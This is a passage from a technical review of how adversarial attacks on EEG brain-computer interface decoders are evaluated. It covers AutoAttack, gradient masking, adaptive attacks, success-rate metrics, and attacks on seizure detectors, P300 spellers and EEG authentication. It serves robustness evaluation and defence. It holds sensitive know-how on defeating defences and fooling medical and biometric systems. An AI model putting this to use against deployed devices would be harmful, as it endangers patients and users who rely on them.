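### Minimum-norm attacks and AutoAttack

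PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest loss within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the decoder err:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the label of x + δ is wrong

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two common definitions of robustness, worst-case accuracy at a budget ε and the smallest perturbation norm that causes an error, r(x), and explains that computing either exactly is usually intractable. Worst-case accuracy at ε is the share of trials whose r(x) is greater than ε, so one set of minimum norms gives the whole robustness curve. An attack may find a successful perturbation that is not the smallest, which makes the resulting curve too high.

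The result of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack depends on c, the weight of its penalty for a correct label. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the trial and the decoder still labels it correctly, while too large a value changes the label with a bigger perturbation than necessary. Implementations therefore usually search for a suitable c for each trial. Using a single badly chosen value for all trials can make the decoder seem more robust than it is.

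Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, wanted a test that didn't depend on such choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the decoder's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.
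- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the nearest decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the input and keeps the changes that help.

A trial counts as correct only if the decoder classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Combining them helps because attacks with similar scores can succeed on different trials. If two attacks each leave 60% of trials correct but succeed on entirely different trials, only 20% remain correct under both. The white-box figures from Jia and colleagues are averages over attacks, so worst-case accuracy is probably lower still.

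AutoAttack was designed for images, and two of its components fit EEG poorly. The APGD-DLR loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so it needs at least three classes, but P300 and ERN tasks have only two. A study that runs AutoAttack on these tasks must have changed or dropped that component, and readers need to know which. Square Attack relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but the rows of an EEG trial are electrodes in the order the file lists them, so a square patch may combine distant parts of the scalp.

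AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack, even on images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended image classifiers, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

### Gradient masking

A decoder masks its gradients if following them doesn't lead to a harmful perturbation even though one exists. This can happen without any improvement in the decoder. Suppose a developer multiplies a two-class decoder's logits by 1,000. The larger logit is still the larger one, so every label stays the same, with or without a perturbation. But if the decoder gets a trial right by a margin of m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to

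1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 turns a margin of 1 into 1,000, and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and PGD stays at its random starting point. Attacked accuracy would be close to clean accuracy, although the decoder is exactly as fragile as before. The CW penalty avoids this problem because it uses the logits directly. The difference of logits ratio also avoids it when there are three or more classes, because the factor of 1,000 cancels.

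Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can make gradients unusable. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because a processing step rounds its input. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large over very long chains of computation.

### Checks on the attack

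Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turned similar advice into a checklist. Most of the checks compare one attack with another, so they require little beyond computing time.

**Iterative attacks should lower accuracy more than single-step ones.** Chen and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on the same decoders. For an undefended EEGNet on four-class motor imagery at a budget of 0.05, the accuracies were 1.66%, 1.05% and 0.94%, which is the expected order, though the differences are small. Across all the networks and training methods they tried on that dataset, accuracy under FGSM was at most 1.8 points higher than under AutoAttack. In a few cases PGD was weaker than FGSM, by at most 0.14 points, or about 11 of 7,776 decisions. *AERIAL* also found a narrow gap, which grew from 0.06 points at a budget of 0.001 to 0.93 points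 at 0.01.

The loss of these small networks must be fairly close to linear over such short distances. This offers some reassurance about the 2019 FGSM results, but not about results for a decoder whose defence distorts or hides the gradient.

**Adding steps or restarts to a strong enough attack should change accuracy little.** In a pilot test at a budget of 0.005, *AERIAL* measured the same mean accuracy, 37.36%, after 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD. More steps of the same attack would probably not have lowered accuracy further, but a different loss or starting point might have.

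**Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows.** With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace a left-hand trial with a right-hand one, so every decoder should fail. Bindra's PGD passes this check. At the largest budget, accuracy was 3.0% for EEGNet, 0.3% for CSP+LDA and 2.7% for FBCSP+LDA, which applies CSP in several frequency bands. However, passing at a large budget doesn't show that the attack was close to optimal at a small one.

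A strong attack does not always reduce accuracy to zero. On a two-class task, an attack that uses the decoder's own predictions as labels leaves accuracy near one minus the clean accuracy, as in the 2019 test. A decoder that gives every trial the same label can't be attacked at all. In a case close to this in *AERIAL*, removing 70% of EEGNet's weights lowered clean accuracy to 26.0%, about chance for four classes. PGD lowered it only to 24.0%, the highest attacked accuracy of any EEGNet version in the comparison. *AERIAL* rightly treats this result as a failure of compression, not as robustness.

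**Transfer attacks should not beat white-box attacks.** If they do, the white-box attack missed harmful perturbations. *AERIAL* used this check on EEGNet with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, since rounding is a common cause of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on the rounded network lowered its accuracy to 22.57%, and those computed on the full-precision network lowered it to 22.78%. If rounding had hidden useful gradients, the transferred perturbations should have lowered accuracy clearly more.

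This check can also raise a false alarm. In Zhang and Wu's cross-subject ERN test, a DeepCNN substitute beat the white-box attack on EEGNet, but the attacks used different predicted labels. A fair comparison requires both attacks to use the same labels.

**Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget. If any of them succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is faulty. Finding none is little evidence that the decoder is robust. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

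**Attacked accuracy should not exceed clean accuracy.** The attacker can always leave a trial unchanged, so the worst permitted perturbation can't improve the result. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report figures that break this rule. They converted EEG into spectrogram images with values from 0 to 1 and ran FGSM on four networks. Two of the rows are:

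| Network | Baseline | "After attack" | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | 47.66% | 6.17% | 99.44% | 95.18% | 90.51% |
| Their own network | 88.21% | 73.02% | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.94% |

A budget of 0.5 is half the full range of the image, so near-perfect accuracy would be extraordinary. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results look unusually strong and credit the spectrograms, consistent training and an ensemble of networks. More likely, the last three columns describe different networks from the first two. The paper's keywords include adversarial training, and one of its confusion matrices shows a "robust model". A network trained on FGSM perturbations can learn to predict the label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD, which would have been an obvious way to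 test this explanation, but they give results only for FGSM.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

General checks can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. For each defence, they read the paper and the source code, worked out why the original attack might have failed and designed a new one accordingly. They concluded that the tests had been inadequate, not that the underlying techniques were worthless.

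Completing a checklist doesn't show that an attack was strong enough. In a later revision, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist from Carlini and colleagues item by item. Under adaptive attacks, it lists CW, PGD and an attack designed for its own model, but only the last is adaptive in the relevant sense, because CW and PGD are general-purpose methods.

In EEG, an ordinary processing step can act as an accidental defence if the attack ignores it. An attack can compute its gradient through much classical feature extraction, just as it can through filters and frequency transforms. If w is a CSP filter, the corresponding feature is essentially the log power of the filtered trial, and its gradient has a simple form:

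feature = log(wᵀx xᵀw)

gradient = 2w wᵀx / (wᵀx xᵀw)

CSP+LDA is therefore as vulnerable to gradient attacks as a neural network. At Bindra's budget of 0.25, PGD lowered its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 26 for EEGNet. Zhang and Wu had tested a classical P300 decoder only with transfer attacks. Perturbations computed on EEGNet lowered the classical decoder's balanced accuracy from 0.893 to 0.642, and random noise lowered it to 0.778. Zhang and Wu cautioned that classical decoders might need a different attack.

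Clipping and rounding can both produce zero gradients, but they need different treatment. If preprocessing clips amplitudes at ±5, a small change to an amplitude of 7 has no effect, so the zero gradient is correct. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, yet a small change can still move a value to the next level. Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real rounding to compute the decoder's output but replaces it with a smooth function, often one that returns its input unchanged, when computing the gradient. The same approach could work for automatic artefact removal that deletes a component whenever it crosses a threshold.

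When an attack relies on a simulation of a processing step, the simulation also has to match the real step. *AERIAL* attacked its 8-bit decoders through a differentiable simulation of rounding, then ran clean and perturbed trials on a small embedded computer. The simulated decoders' predictions matched those from the device in 95 to 98% of cases.

Random steps need averaging. Suppose a decoder shifts each trial by a random number of samples before classifying it. The gradient for one shift may be useless for the next, so the attack averages over K random shifts t₁ to t_K:

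average gradient = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ J(θ, tₖ(x), y)

Athalye and colleagues call averaging the gradient over K random shifts "expectation over transformation". The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so 100 shifts give a gradient ten times as precise as one. The tester should then measure accuracy with new random shifts. If the tester instead repeated the classification until the decoder made one mistake, an error caused by an unlucky shift would count as a successful attack.

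When Chen and colleagues aligned the recordings of a session, they computed the perturbations after alignment. Under PGD at 0.05, an ordinarily trained EEGNet kept 19.0% accuracy with alignment and 1.1% without it, but the same nominal budget allows different changes to the recording in the two cases.

Suppose two neighbouring channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98. Their sum has 99 times the power of their difference. Alignment makes these powers equal, which increases the amplitude of the difference about tenfold relative to the sum. A small perturbation that raises one channel and lowers the other would grow by the same factor. Only an attack applied before alignment can exploit this, so part of the apparent benefit might disappear under an adaptive attack.

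### The trial-averaging experiment

Zhang and Wu's experiment with averaged P300 trials shows how much stronger an attack can be when it is adapted to the averaging step. Attacking ten trials separately before averaging them lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 0.957 to 0.246, while attacking the average directly lowered it to 0.043. DeepCNN's accuracy fell from 0.933 to 0.317 under the first attack and to 0.082 under the second.

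The figure of 0.246 might suggest that averaging protects about a fifth of EEGNet's decisions. But the attack behind it tried to change the label of each single trial, and this decoder never classifies single trials. An adapted attack includes the averaging in the gradient calculation. Let x̄ be the average of trials x₁ to x₁₀. By the chain rule, the gradient for any one of them is

∇ J with respect to xₖ = (1/10) · ∇ J with respect to x̄

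The gradient is the same for all ten trials, and taking its sign removes the factor of 1/10. FGSM therefore adds the same pattern of +ε and −ε to every trial. Averaging leaves this pattern unchanged, so every entry of x̄ moves by exactly ε, just as if the attacker had perturbed the average directly. An attacker restricted to changes of 0.1 in each single trial can therefore reach the lower accuracy of 0.043. If the ten patterns were computed separately and their signs were unrelated, the typical change in the average would be only 0.1/√10, about 0.03.

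So within this budget, averaging offers no protection beyond what the 0.043 leaves. It does make the attack harder to carry out, because the attacker needs all ten trials before computing the change to the first.

### Settings in recent EEG studies

The studies differ as much in how they check their attacks as in the attacks themselves.

| Study | Attack settings | Evidence of attack strength |
|---|---|---|
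| Chen and colleagues | PGD with 20 steps of ε/10; AutoAttack with 20 steps | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on the same decoders at three budgets |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and two black-box attacks | White-box and black-box results, each at three budgets |
| Bindra | PGD with 40 steps and 2 restarts | Accuracy near zero at the largest of five budgets |
| *AERIAL* | PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 and 5 restarts | Comparison of 10, 20 and 50 steps; comparison with FGSM; transfer in both directions |
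| Chowdhury and Hossain | FGSM | Three budgets, with accuracies above the clean baseline |

*AERIAL* makes the most thorough case for a single attack, while Chen and colleagues cover a wider range of methods. The two approaches complement each other because extra steps and restarts show whether one search has finished, while a different loss or a gradient-free attack can show that it was searching in the wrong place. Both kinds of check give much the same result as FGSM on an undefended EEGNet, but they matter most for a decoder that seems to resist attack.

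## Attack success rate, attacked accuracy and clean accuracy

In an attack test, the decoder labels each trial twice, once from the clean recording and once from the perturbed one. Studies summarise these pairs of labels with different formulas, so the same attack on the same decoder can have a "success rate" of 72%, 83% or 84%.

### Four groups of trials

Comparing both labels with the true one sorts the trials into four groups of sizes a, b, c and d, which add up to n:

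| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | a | b |
| Wrong before the attack | c | d |

For example, the universal perturbation that Liu and colleagues computed for EEGNet lowered raw accuracy on within-subject P300 trials from 0.81 to 0.17 and balanced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.50. One trial in six is a target, so the two clean figures imply that EEGNet was right on 82% of non-targets and 76% of targets. Under the perturbation, it labelled practically every trial "target". Per 1,000 trials, this gives a = 127, b = 683, c = 40 and d = 150. The 40 trials in group c are targets that EEGNet missed at first and then got right because of the attack.

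| Measure | Formula | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (a + b)/n | all trials | 81% |
| Attacked accuracy | (a + c)/n | all trials | 17% |
| Accuracy drop | (b − c)/n | all trials | 64 points |
| Relative drop | (b − c)/(a + b) | initially correct trials | 79% |
| Attack success rate, untargeted | b/(a + b) | initially correct trials | 84% |
| Error rate after the attack | (b + d)/n | all trials | 83% |
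| Flip rate | trials whose label changed/n | all trials | 72% |

In a two-class task, the flip rate is (b + c)/n, because a trial that is misclassified both times has the same predicted label both times. With more classes, the flip rate also includes trials whose prediction changed from one wrong label to another.

Balanced accuracy needs separate counts for each class. With K classes, n_k trials in class k and r_k of them correct, it is

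balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ r_k/n_k

In the example it falls by 29 points, less than half the drop in raw accuracy, because the attack improves performance on targets while severely reducing it on non-targets.

### One name, several denominators

*SW-ProxyCE* calculates attack success rate over initially correct trials. This is the natural choice because an attack can only spoil a correct decision. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image classifiers, uses the same formula for each class, calls it the "fooling rate" and averages it over the classes.

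Liu and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the flip rate. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which tests networks that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, uses a third definition. For untargeted attacks, its success rate is the share of all signals that the network mislabels after the attack, including those it already mislabelled before. By this definition, an attack that changed none of a decoder's predictions would have a 55% success rate if the decoder had 45% clean accuracy.

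Attacked accuracy has two versions as well. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attacks only the samples that the classifier gets right and leaves the others unchanged. Group c is then empty, and the measures fit together neatly:

attacked accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Most EEG studies perturb every trial, so this equation doesn't hold for them unless no wrong trial becomes right.

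For a targeted attack, the useful denominator is the trials that did not already have the attacker's chosen label:

targeted success rate = trials moved into the chosen class / trials with another label before

Liu and colleagues instead report a "target rate", the share of all trials that end up in the chosen class. When they steered ShallowCNN towards "non-target" on P300 trials from new people, the target rate was 89%. But the network had already labelled 65% of the clean trials "non-target", which left only 35% for the attack to change. After the attack, 11% of all trials still had the other label, so the targeted success rate could be as low as 1 − 0.11/0.35, or about 69%.

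### Rankings can reverse

Accuracy loss and attack success rate can rank decoders differently. Suppose an attack reduces decoder A's accuracy from 90% to 45% and decoder B's from 50% to 20%, and no wrong trial becomes right. B looks more robust by accuracy loss (30 points against A's 45), but A is more robust by success rate, because the attack succeeded on half of A's correct trials (45 of 90) and 60% of B's (30 of 50).

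The accuracy drop makes weak decoders look more robust than they are, because a decoder can't lose more accuracy than it had. The attack success rate corrects for this but doesn't show how accurate the decoder was before the attack. A decoder that falls from 30% to 27% has a success rate of only 10%, even though its accuracy is probably too low for most uses. Attacked accuracy is the most relevant figure for someone who has to rely on the decoder during an attack, and on that measure A is clearly better at 45% than B at 20%.

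### What two accuracies reveal about success

Many studies report only accuracies. Chowdhury and Hossain, for example, evaluate their networks by average and balanced accuracy across subjects, each averaged over ten runs. A reader can calculate the accuracy drop from such figures but can only bound the success rate.

Let A be clean accuracy and A′ attacked accuracy. If the attack lowered accuracy, the lowest possible success rate is the one in which every trial that is right afterwards was also right before:

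lowest = 1 − A′/A

The highest is the one in which as many of them as possible were wrong before. At most 1 − A of all trials were wrong, so at least A + A′ − 1 stayed right, provided that this number is positive:

highest = 1 − max(0, A + A′ − 1)/A

Zhang and Wu's attack on EEGNet lowered its within-subject P300 accuracy from 0.817 to 0.195, or from 0.8168 to 0.1947 before rounding. Per 10,000 trials, the extremes are:

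| Trials | Lowest success | Highest success |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 1,947 | 115 |
| Right before, wrong after | 6,221 | 8,053 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 1,832 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 1,832 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 76.2% | 98.6% |

The true value is probably near the top of this range, because this attack on the predicted label also makes wrong predictions correct. The lowest value would require the attack to flip three quarters of the correct predictions and none of the wrong ones, which is implausible because wrong predictions tend to be less certain.

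If the 98.6% figure is correct, attacking only the trials EEGNet initially classified correctly would have left it with an accuracy of about 1%, not 19.5%. Both figures are valid, but they aren't directly comparable.

The limits are also approximate, because the accuracies are means over eight people. Suppose one person's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% and another's from 60% to 20%. The mean accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, which implies a success rate of at least 75%. But the minimums for the two people are 80% and 67%, so the mean success rate could be as low as 73%.

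For A′ below A, the gap between the two limits is the smaller of A′ and 1 − A, divided by A. The gap is narrow when the decoder is accurate or the attack leaves little accuracy, and very wide when a mediocre decoder keeps much of its accuracy. *SW-ProxyCE* reports both accuracies and success rates, so it shows where success rates can fall between the limits. The table covers three fine-tuned decoders for three-class emotion recognition, tested on new people from the SEED dataset. The last two columns are estimates, because a product of two means is not exactly the mean of the products.

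| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Limits on success | Reported success | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 55.6% | 48.2% | 13–93% | 41.3% | 23% of trials | 16% of trials |
| CBraMod | 53.0% | 45.1% | 15–100% | 35.3% | 19% | 11% |
| Neuro-GPT | 53.7% | 48.6% | 9–96% | 13.0% | 7% | 2% |

The attack lowered LaBraM's accuracy by only 7.4 points but overturned 41% of its correct decisions. Trials that changed from wrong to right offset about two thirds of those losses. Some trials improved even though the attack used true labels. It computed its perturbations on the public encoder, and a perturbation that moves a trial away from the true class there can move it towards that class in the private decoder.

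The choice of measure also affects comparisons between attacks. Across the 36 combinations in *SW-ProxyCE*, the main attack's success rate is about twice that of the task-agnostic attack (43.7% against 22.3%), but its accuracy drop is 3.6 times as large (24.2 against 6.8 points). The task-agnostic attack changes many labels without regard to the classes, so more of its changes cancel out in the accuracy figure.

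A study can avoid this guesswork by publishing a, b, c and d for each decoder, attack and budget. Readers can then calculate any of the untargeted measures except the multi-class flip rate, which also requires the number of trials that changed from one wrong label to another. Separate tables for each class and each person would let readers calculate balanced accuracy and compare individuals too. All these counts fit in a few lines of a supplement.

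### Accuracy below chance

EEGNet's attacked accuracy of 19.5% is far worse than guessing, so the decoder's output must still depend strongly on the class. Swapping its two output labels would raise this accuracy to 80.5%.

Swapping the labels would not work as a defence, because it would ruin performance on clean trials and an attacker who knew about it could reverse the attack. Some of the information also comes from the perturbation itself, since Zhang and Wu computed it from the label EEGNet gave the clean trial. Still, accuracy below chance is evidence of systematic flipping rather than lost information.

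Raw and balanced accuracy together distinguish flipping from a collapse into one class. For within-subject P300 trials, the two figures imply these accuracies for EEGNet:

| Attack | Raw | Balanced | Targets | Non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2019 test) | 0.817 | 0.792 | 75% | 83% |
| Per-trial, budget 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 26% | 18% |
| Universal, budget 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | almost 100% | under 1% |

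Perfect flipping would have left accuracies of 25% for targets and 17% for non-targets, so the per-trial attack reversed nearly all decisions in both classes. The decoder's output therefore still carries information about the class. Under the universal perturbation, the raw accuracy is nearly the same, but the output no longer depends on the class and so carries no such information.

Attacked accuracy thus has several reference points. An attack that uses the true labels could reduce it to zero. Flipping every decision of a two-class decoder leaves 1 − A (here 0.183). An attack that removes the class information or forces one output leaves chance level, a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Random guessing would also give 50%, so it would be a mistake to describe an accuracy of 50% as half of the decisions surviving.

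With more than two classes, pushing a misclassified trial away from its predicted class may move it to another wrong class. Zhang and Wu's attack reduced EEGNet's accuracy on four-class motor imagery to 15.6%, below the chance level of 25%. Before the attack, EEGNet had misclassified 33% of trials. If all of these had moved at random to one of the other three classes, a third of them, or 11% of all trials, would have become correct. Most of the remaining 15.6% may therefore be accidental corrections.

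### What noise of the same size does

In the 2019 test, random noise of the same size as the attack barely reduced accuracy, but some decoders are more sensitive to such noise. Cong and colleagues compared their attack with Gaussian noise on SEED, and the table gives the within-subject balanced accuracy of fine-tuned decoders.

| Encoder | Clean | Gaussian noise | Task-agnostic attack | *SW-ProxyCE* |
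|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 86.0% | 71.2% | 46.5% | 44.9% |
| CBraMod | 87.0% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 72.5% |
| Neuro-GPT | 73.7% | 73.5% | 71.0% | 64.1% |

LaBraM's accuracy fell 41.1 points under attack, from 86.0% to 44.9%, but noise alone lowered it by 14.8 points, more than a third as much. Noise accounts for a tenth of the loss under attack for CBraMod and almost none of it for Neuro-GPT. A report that gave only LaBraM's accuracy before and after the attack would leave out its trouble with ordinary noise. The task-agnostic attack is a second useful control. It lowered LaBraM's accuracy nearly as much as the main attack did, so knowledge of the emotion classes added less than two points to the loss.

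The 26.3 points left after subtracting the noise loss from the attack loss may not measure the adversarial effect, because the two losses need not be additive. Many of the trials that become misclassified under noise would also be misclassified under the attack. Reporting the noise and attack figures side by side avoids assuming that the losses are additive.

A noise control also needs a success rate, because accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change. On within-subject motor imagery, a linear probe on LaBraM had an accuracy of 54.37% both with and without Gaussian noise, yet the noise overturned 12.6% of its correct decisions. The published percentages fit a test set of 504 trials, with 274 classified correctly in each condition. About 35 trials must have changed from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right.

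Targeted attacks need the same noise control. When Liu and colleagues tested EEGNet on motor imagery from people it had not been trained on, the network labelled 25% of clean trials "tongue". Noise raised this to 54%, and the targeted perturbation raised it to 100%. The attack therefore added 75 percentage points over clean trials, but untargeted noise alone added 29.

Noise of the "same size" as an adversarial perturbation can match its largest change, its power or both. Zhang and Wu's random signs match both for an FGSM perturbation. Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise clipped at the perturbation budget, which has the same largest change as a perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere but only about 52% of its power (2.9 dB less). Their noise control was therefore a little too weak for perturbations close to the full budget. For its P300 speller, *Tiny noise, big mistakes* passed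 Gaussian noise through the same processing as its attack template, gave it the same energy, and averaged the results over ten runs. This comparison is stricter because the noise also has a similar range of frequencies.

### Seizures: missed events and false alarms

A seizure detector can miss seizures or raise false alarms, and these errors have different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of seizures that the detector finds, and the false alarm rate is the number of alarms without a seizure, usually per hour or per day. An attacker might want to suppress alarms or to trigger so many that staff ignore them, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two attacks.

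An attack can even raise accuracy while making a decoder miss more seizures. The seizure dataset in *SW-ProxyCE* has 29,840 four-second windows, and only 9% of them contain a seizure, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate. On new people, the task-agnostic attack raised the accuracy of a linear probe on CBraMod from 66.1% to 69.2%, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 54.0% to 51.8%. If 9% of the new people's windows also contain a seizure, these figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 39% to 31%, while the share of seizure-free windows labelled correctly rose from about 69% to 73%.

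Cong and colleagues score this task by accuracy, balanced accuracy and success rate, so readers have to estimate the clinical measures themselves. For example, with four-second windows, a false alarm rate of 1% could mean 216 false alarms a day. The earlier *RobustSeiz* framework counted false alarms per day, which is closer to what a hospital needs.

Sensitivity also depends on whether it is calculated by window or by seizure. A one-minute seizure covers 15 windows. A detector that flags three of them has a sensitivity of 20% by window but still detects the seizure. An attack could therefore lower sensitivity by window considerably without causing any missed seizures. It could also cause a missed seizure by removing the few remaining detections, while barely changing sensitivity by window.

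### Spellers: wrong letters and information rate

Speller users care about how fast they can write. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* reports an information transfer rate along with the share of correct characters. With Q possible characters, accuracy R and T minutes per character, the rate in bits per minute is

rate = (1/T) · [log₂Q + R·log₂R + (1 − R)·log₂((1 − R)/(Q − 1))]

For the 36-character P300 speller, perfect accuracy gives 5.17 bits per character. The attack reduced User A's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04, which lowers the information per character from 4.27 bits to 0.003. The attacker score of 0.95 gives 4.63 bits by the same formula, so the attacker could write slightly more reliably than the user could without an attack.

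With the full 15 rounds, T is 31.5 seconds, so even a perfect speller would deliver only 9.8 bits per minute. Using fewer rounds makes the speller faster but usually less accurate. More rounds also gave the attacker more chances to add the template, and the attacker score rose with the number of rounds. A comparison of spellers under attack therefore has to include the number of rounds.

For a two-class decoder, the formula gives 1 bit both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, because consistently wrong answers are just as informative to someone who knows they are wrong. A user who sees the wrong letter on the screen gets no benefit from this. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* sets the rate to zero at or below chance, which makes sense for a user but hides evidence that an attack is flipping answers systematically.

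The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong characters, whereas a targeted attack sends them all to one. It also leaves out the selections needed to correct errors. Suppose every wrong letter has to be deleted and the user selects "delete" with the same accuracy R as any letter. Each selection then moves the text forward by 2R − 1 letters on average. For the ALS patient whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 under attack, the information per selection falls by about two thirds, from 5.17 to 1.76 bits, but progress falls by 94%, from one letter per selection to 0.06. At a score of 0.50 or below, the patient would make no progress on average.

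### Authentication: when the attack is unnecessary

An EEG authentication system checks whether a recording comes from the person the user claims to be. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Lowering the acceptance threshold increases false acceptances and reduces false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

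Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, tested identification systems on six public datasets. Their main system describes each trial by how the channels vary together and averages these descriptions into a template for each person. It accepts a new trial that is similar enough to the claimed person's template. They set the similarity threshold to reject about 10% of genuine enrolment trials.

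The attacker has a recording from someone else, can alter it and sees only whether the system accepts the result. An algorithm chooses among eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise, mixing two channels or blending in another trial, and gradually uses the successful ones more often. It made 1,000 attempts for each day of recording. The algorithm gets a higher reward for smaller changes but has no fixed perturbation budget, so the results are not comparable with tests at a given ε.

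Tapal and Bagley's most useful measure is attacker lift, the false acceptance rate with the attack minus the rate for the unaltered recordings:

| Task during recording | Equal error rate | Accepted unaltered | Accepted under attack | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing faces | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.135 | +0.032 |
| Flashing letters | 0.153 | 0.111 | 0.162 | +0.051 |
| Rest, eyes open (first dataset) | 0.389 | 0.818 | 0.784 | −0.034 |
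| Rest, eyes closed (first dataset) | 0.345 | 0.812 | 0.760 | −0.052 |
| Rest, eyes open (second dataset) | 0.492 | 0.896 | 0.857 | −0.039 |
| Rest, eyes closed (second dataset) | 0.391 | 0.842 | 0.788 | −0.054 |
| Motor imagery (first dataset) | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Motor imagery (second dataset) | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.054 | −0.020 |

In the resting-state results, the system accepted 76 to 86% of forgeries, but it accepted an even higher share of impostors' unaltered recordings. Without the column for unaltered recordings, the attack would therefore seem more effective than it was. Even at the equal error rate, the system would still accept 35 to 49% of the unaltered recordings, so the threshold is only part of the problem. Tapal and Bagley conclude that resting-state EEG should not be used for authentication. Two other classifiers and two other ways of describing the signal also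 did poorly on resting-state EEG, which supports that conclusion for covariance and band-power features, though other features might separate people better.

Lift is negative because all eight alterations change the recording and the algorithm had no option to leave it alone. A real attacker would have that option, so the worst case is at least as bad as the higher of the two acceptance rates.

Like an accuracy drop, lift is a net figure. On resting-state recordings, added noise reduced acceptance from over 80% to zero, while mixing channels preserved most of it. This shows that the system does not accept every input, which an average over all alterations would have hidden. On the flashing tasks, the positive lifts are only modest evidence that the attack helps, because they are small compared with the differences between people, whose false acceptance rates under attack had standard deviations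 of 0.119 and 0.068.

A false acceptance rate can also mislead without the false rejection rate, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. With a different classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, attacks on the flashing tasks almost never succeeded. But that system rejected 79% of genuine trials in the faces task and 52% in the letters task, although its threshold was meant to reject about 10%.

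Averages over people can also mislead. Against the main system, an attack that used a trained generator had a mean false acceptance rate of 0.114 on the second motor imagery dataset. The rate was zero for ten of the 20 people and between 0.14 and 0.62 for six others. The mean describes hardly any of them, and those six would have good reason to want their individual rates.

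## How defences change clean and attacked accuracy

Defences are meant to raise attacked accuracy, but many also lower clean accuracy. This loss affects every user, including those who never face an attack, and a motor imagery decoder that is right 60% of the time has little accuracy to spare.

Adversarial training, in which the decoder learns from perturbed trials, is the defence that EEG researchers have studied most. Some recent studies report that it raises both clean and attacked accuracy. But these studies combine it with other changes, especially a preprocessing step called Euclidean alignment, and those changes can raise clean accuracy by themselves.

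### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on clean trials small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ: mean of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimisation outside them. Training approximates the maximum by attacking the current decoder on each batch of trials, then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed trials with their true labels. It computes new perturbations for every batch because those that fooled the previous decoder may not fool the updated one. Each update needs about 20 extra gradient computations with 20-step PGD, but only one with FGSM.

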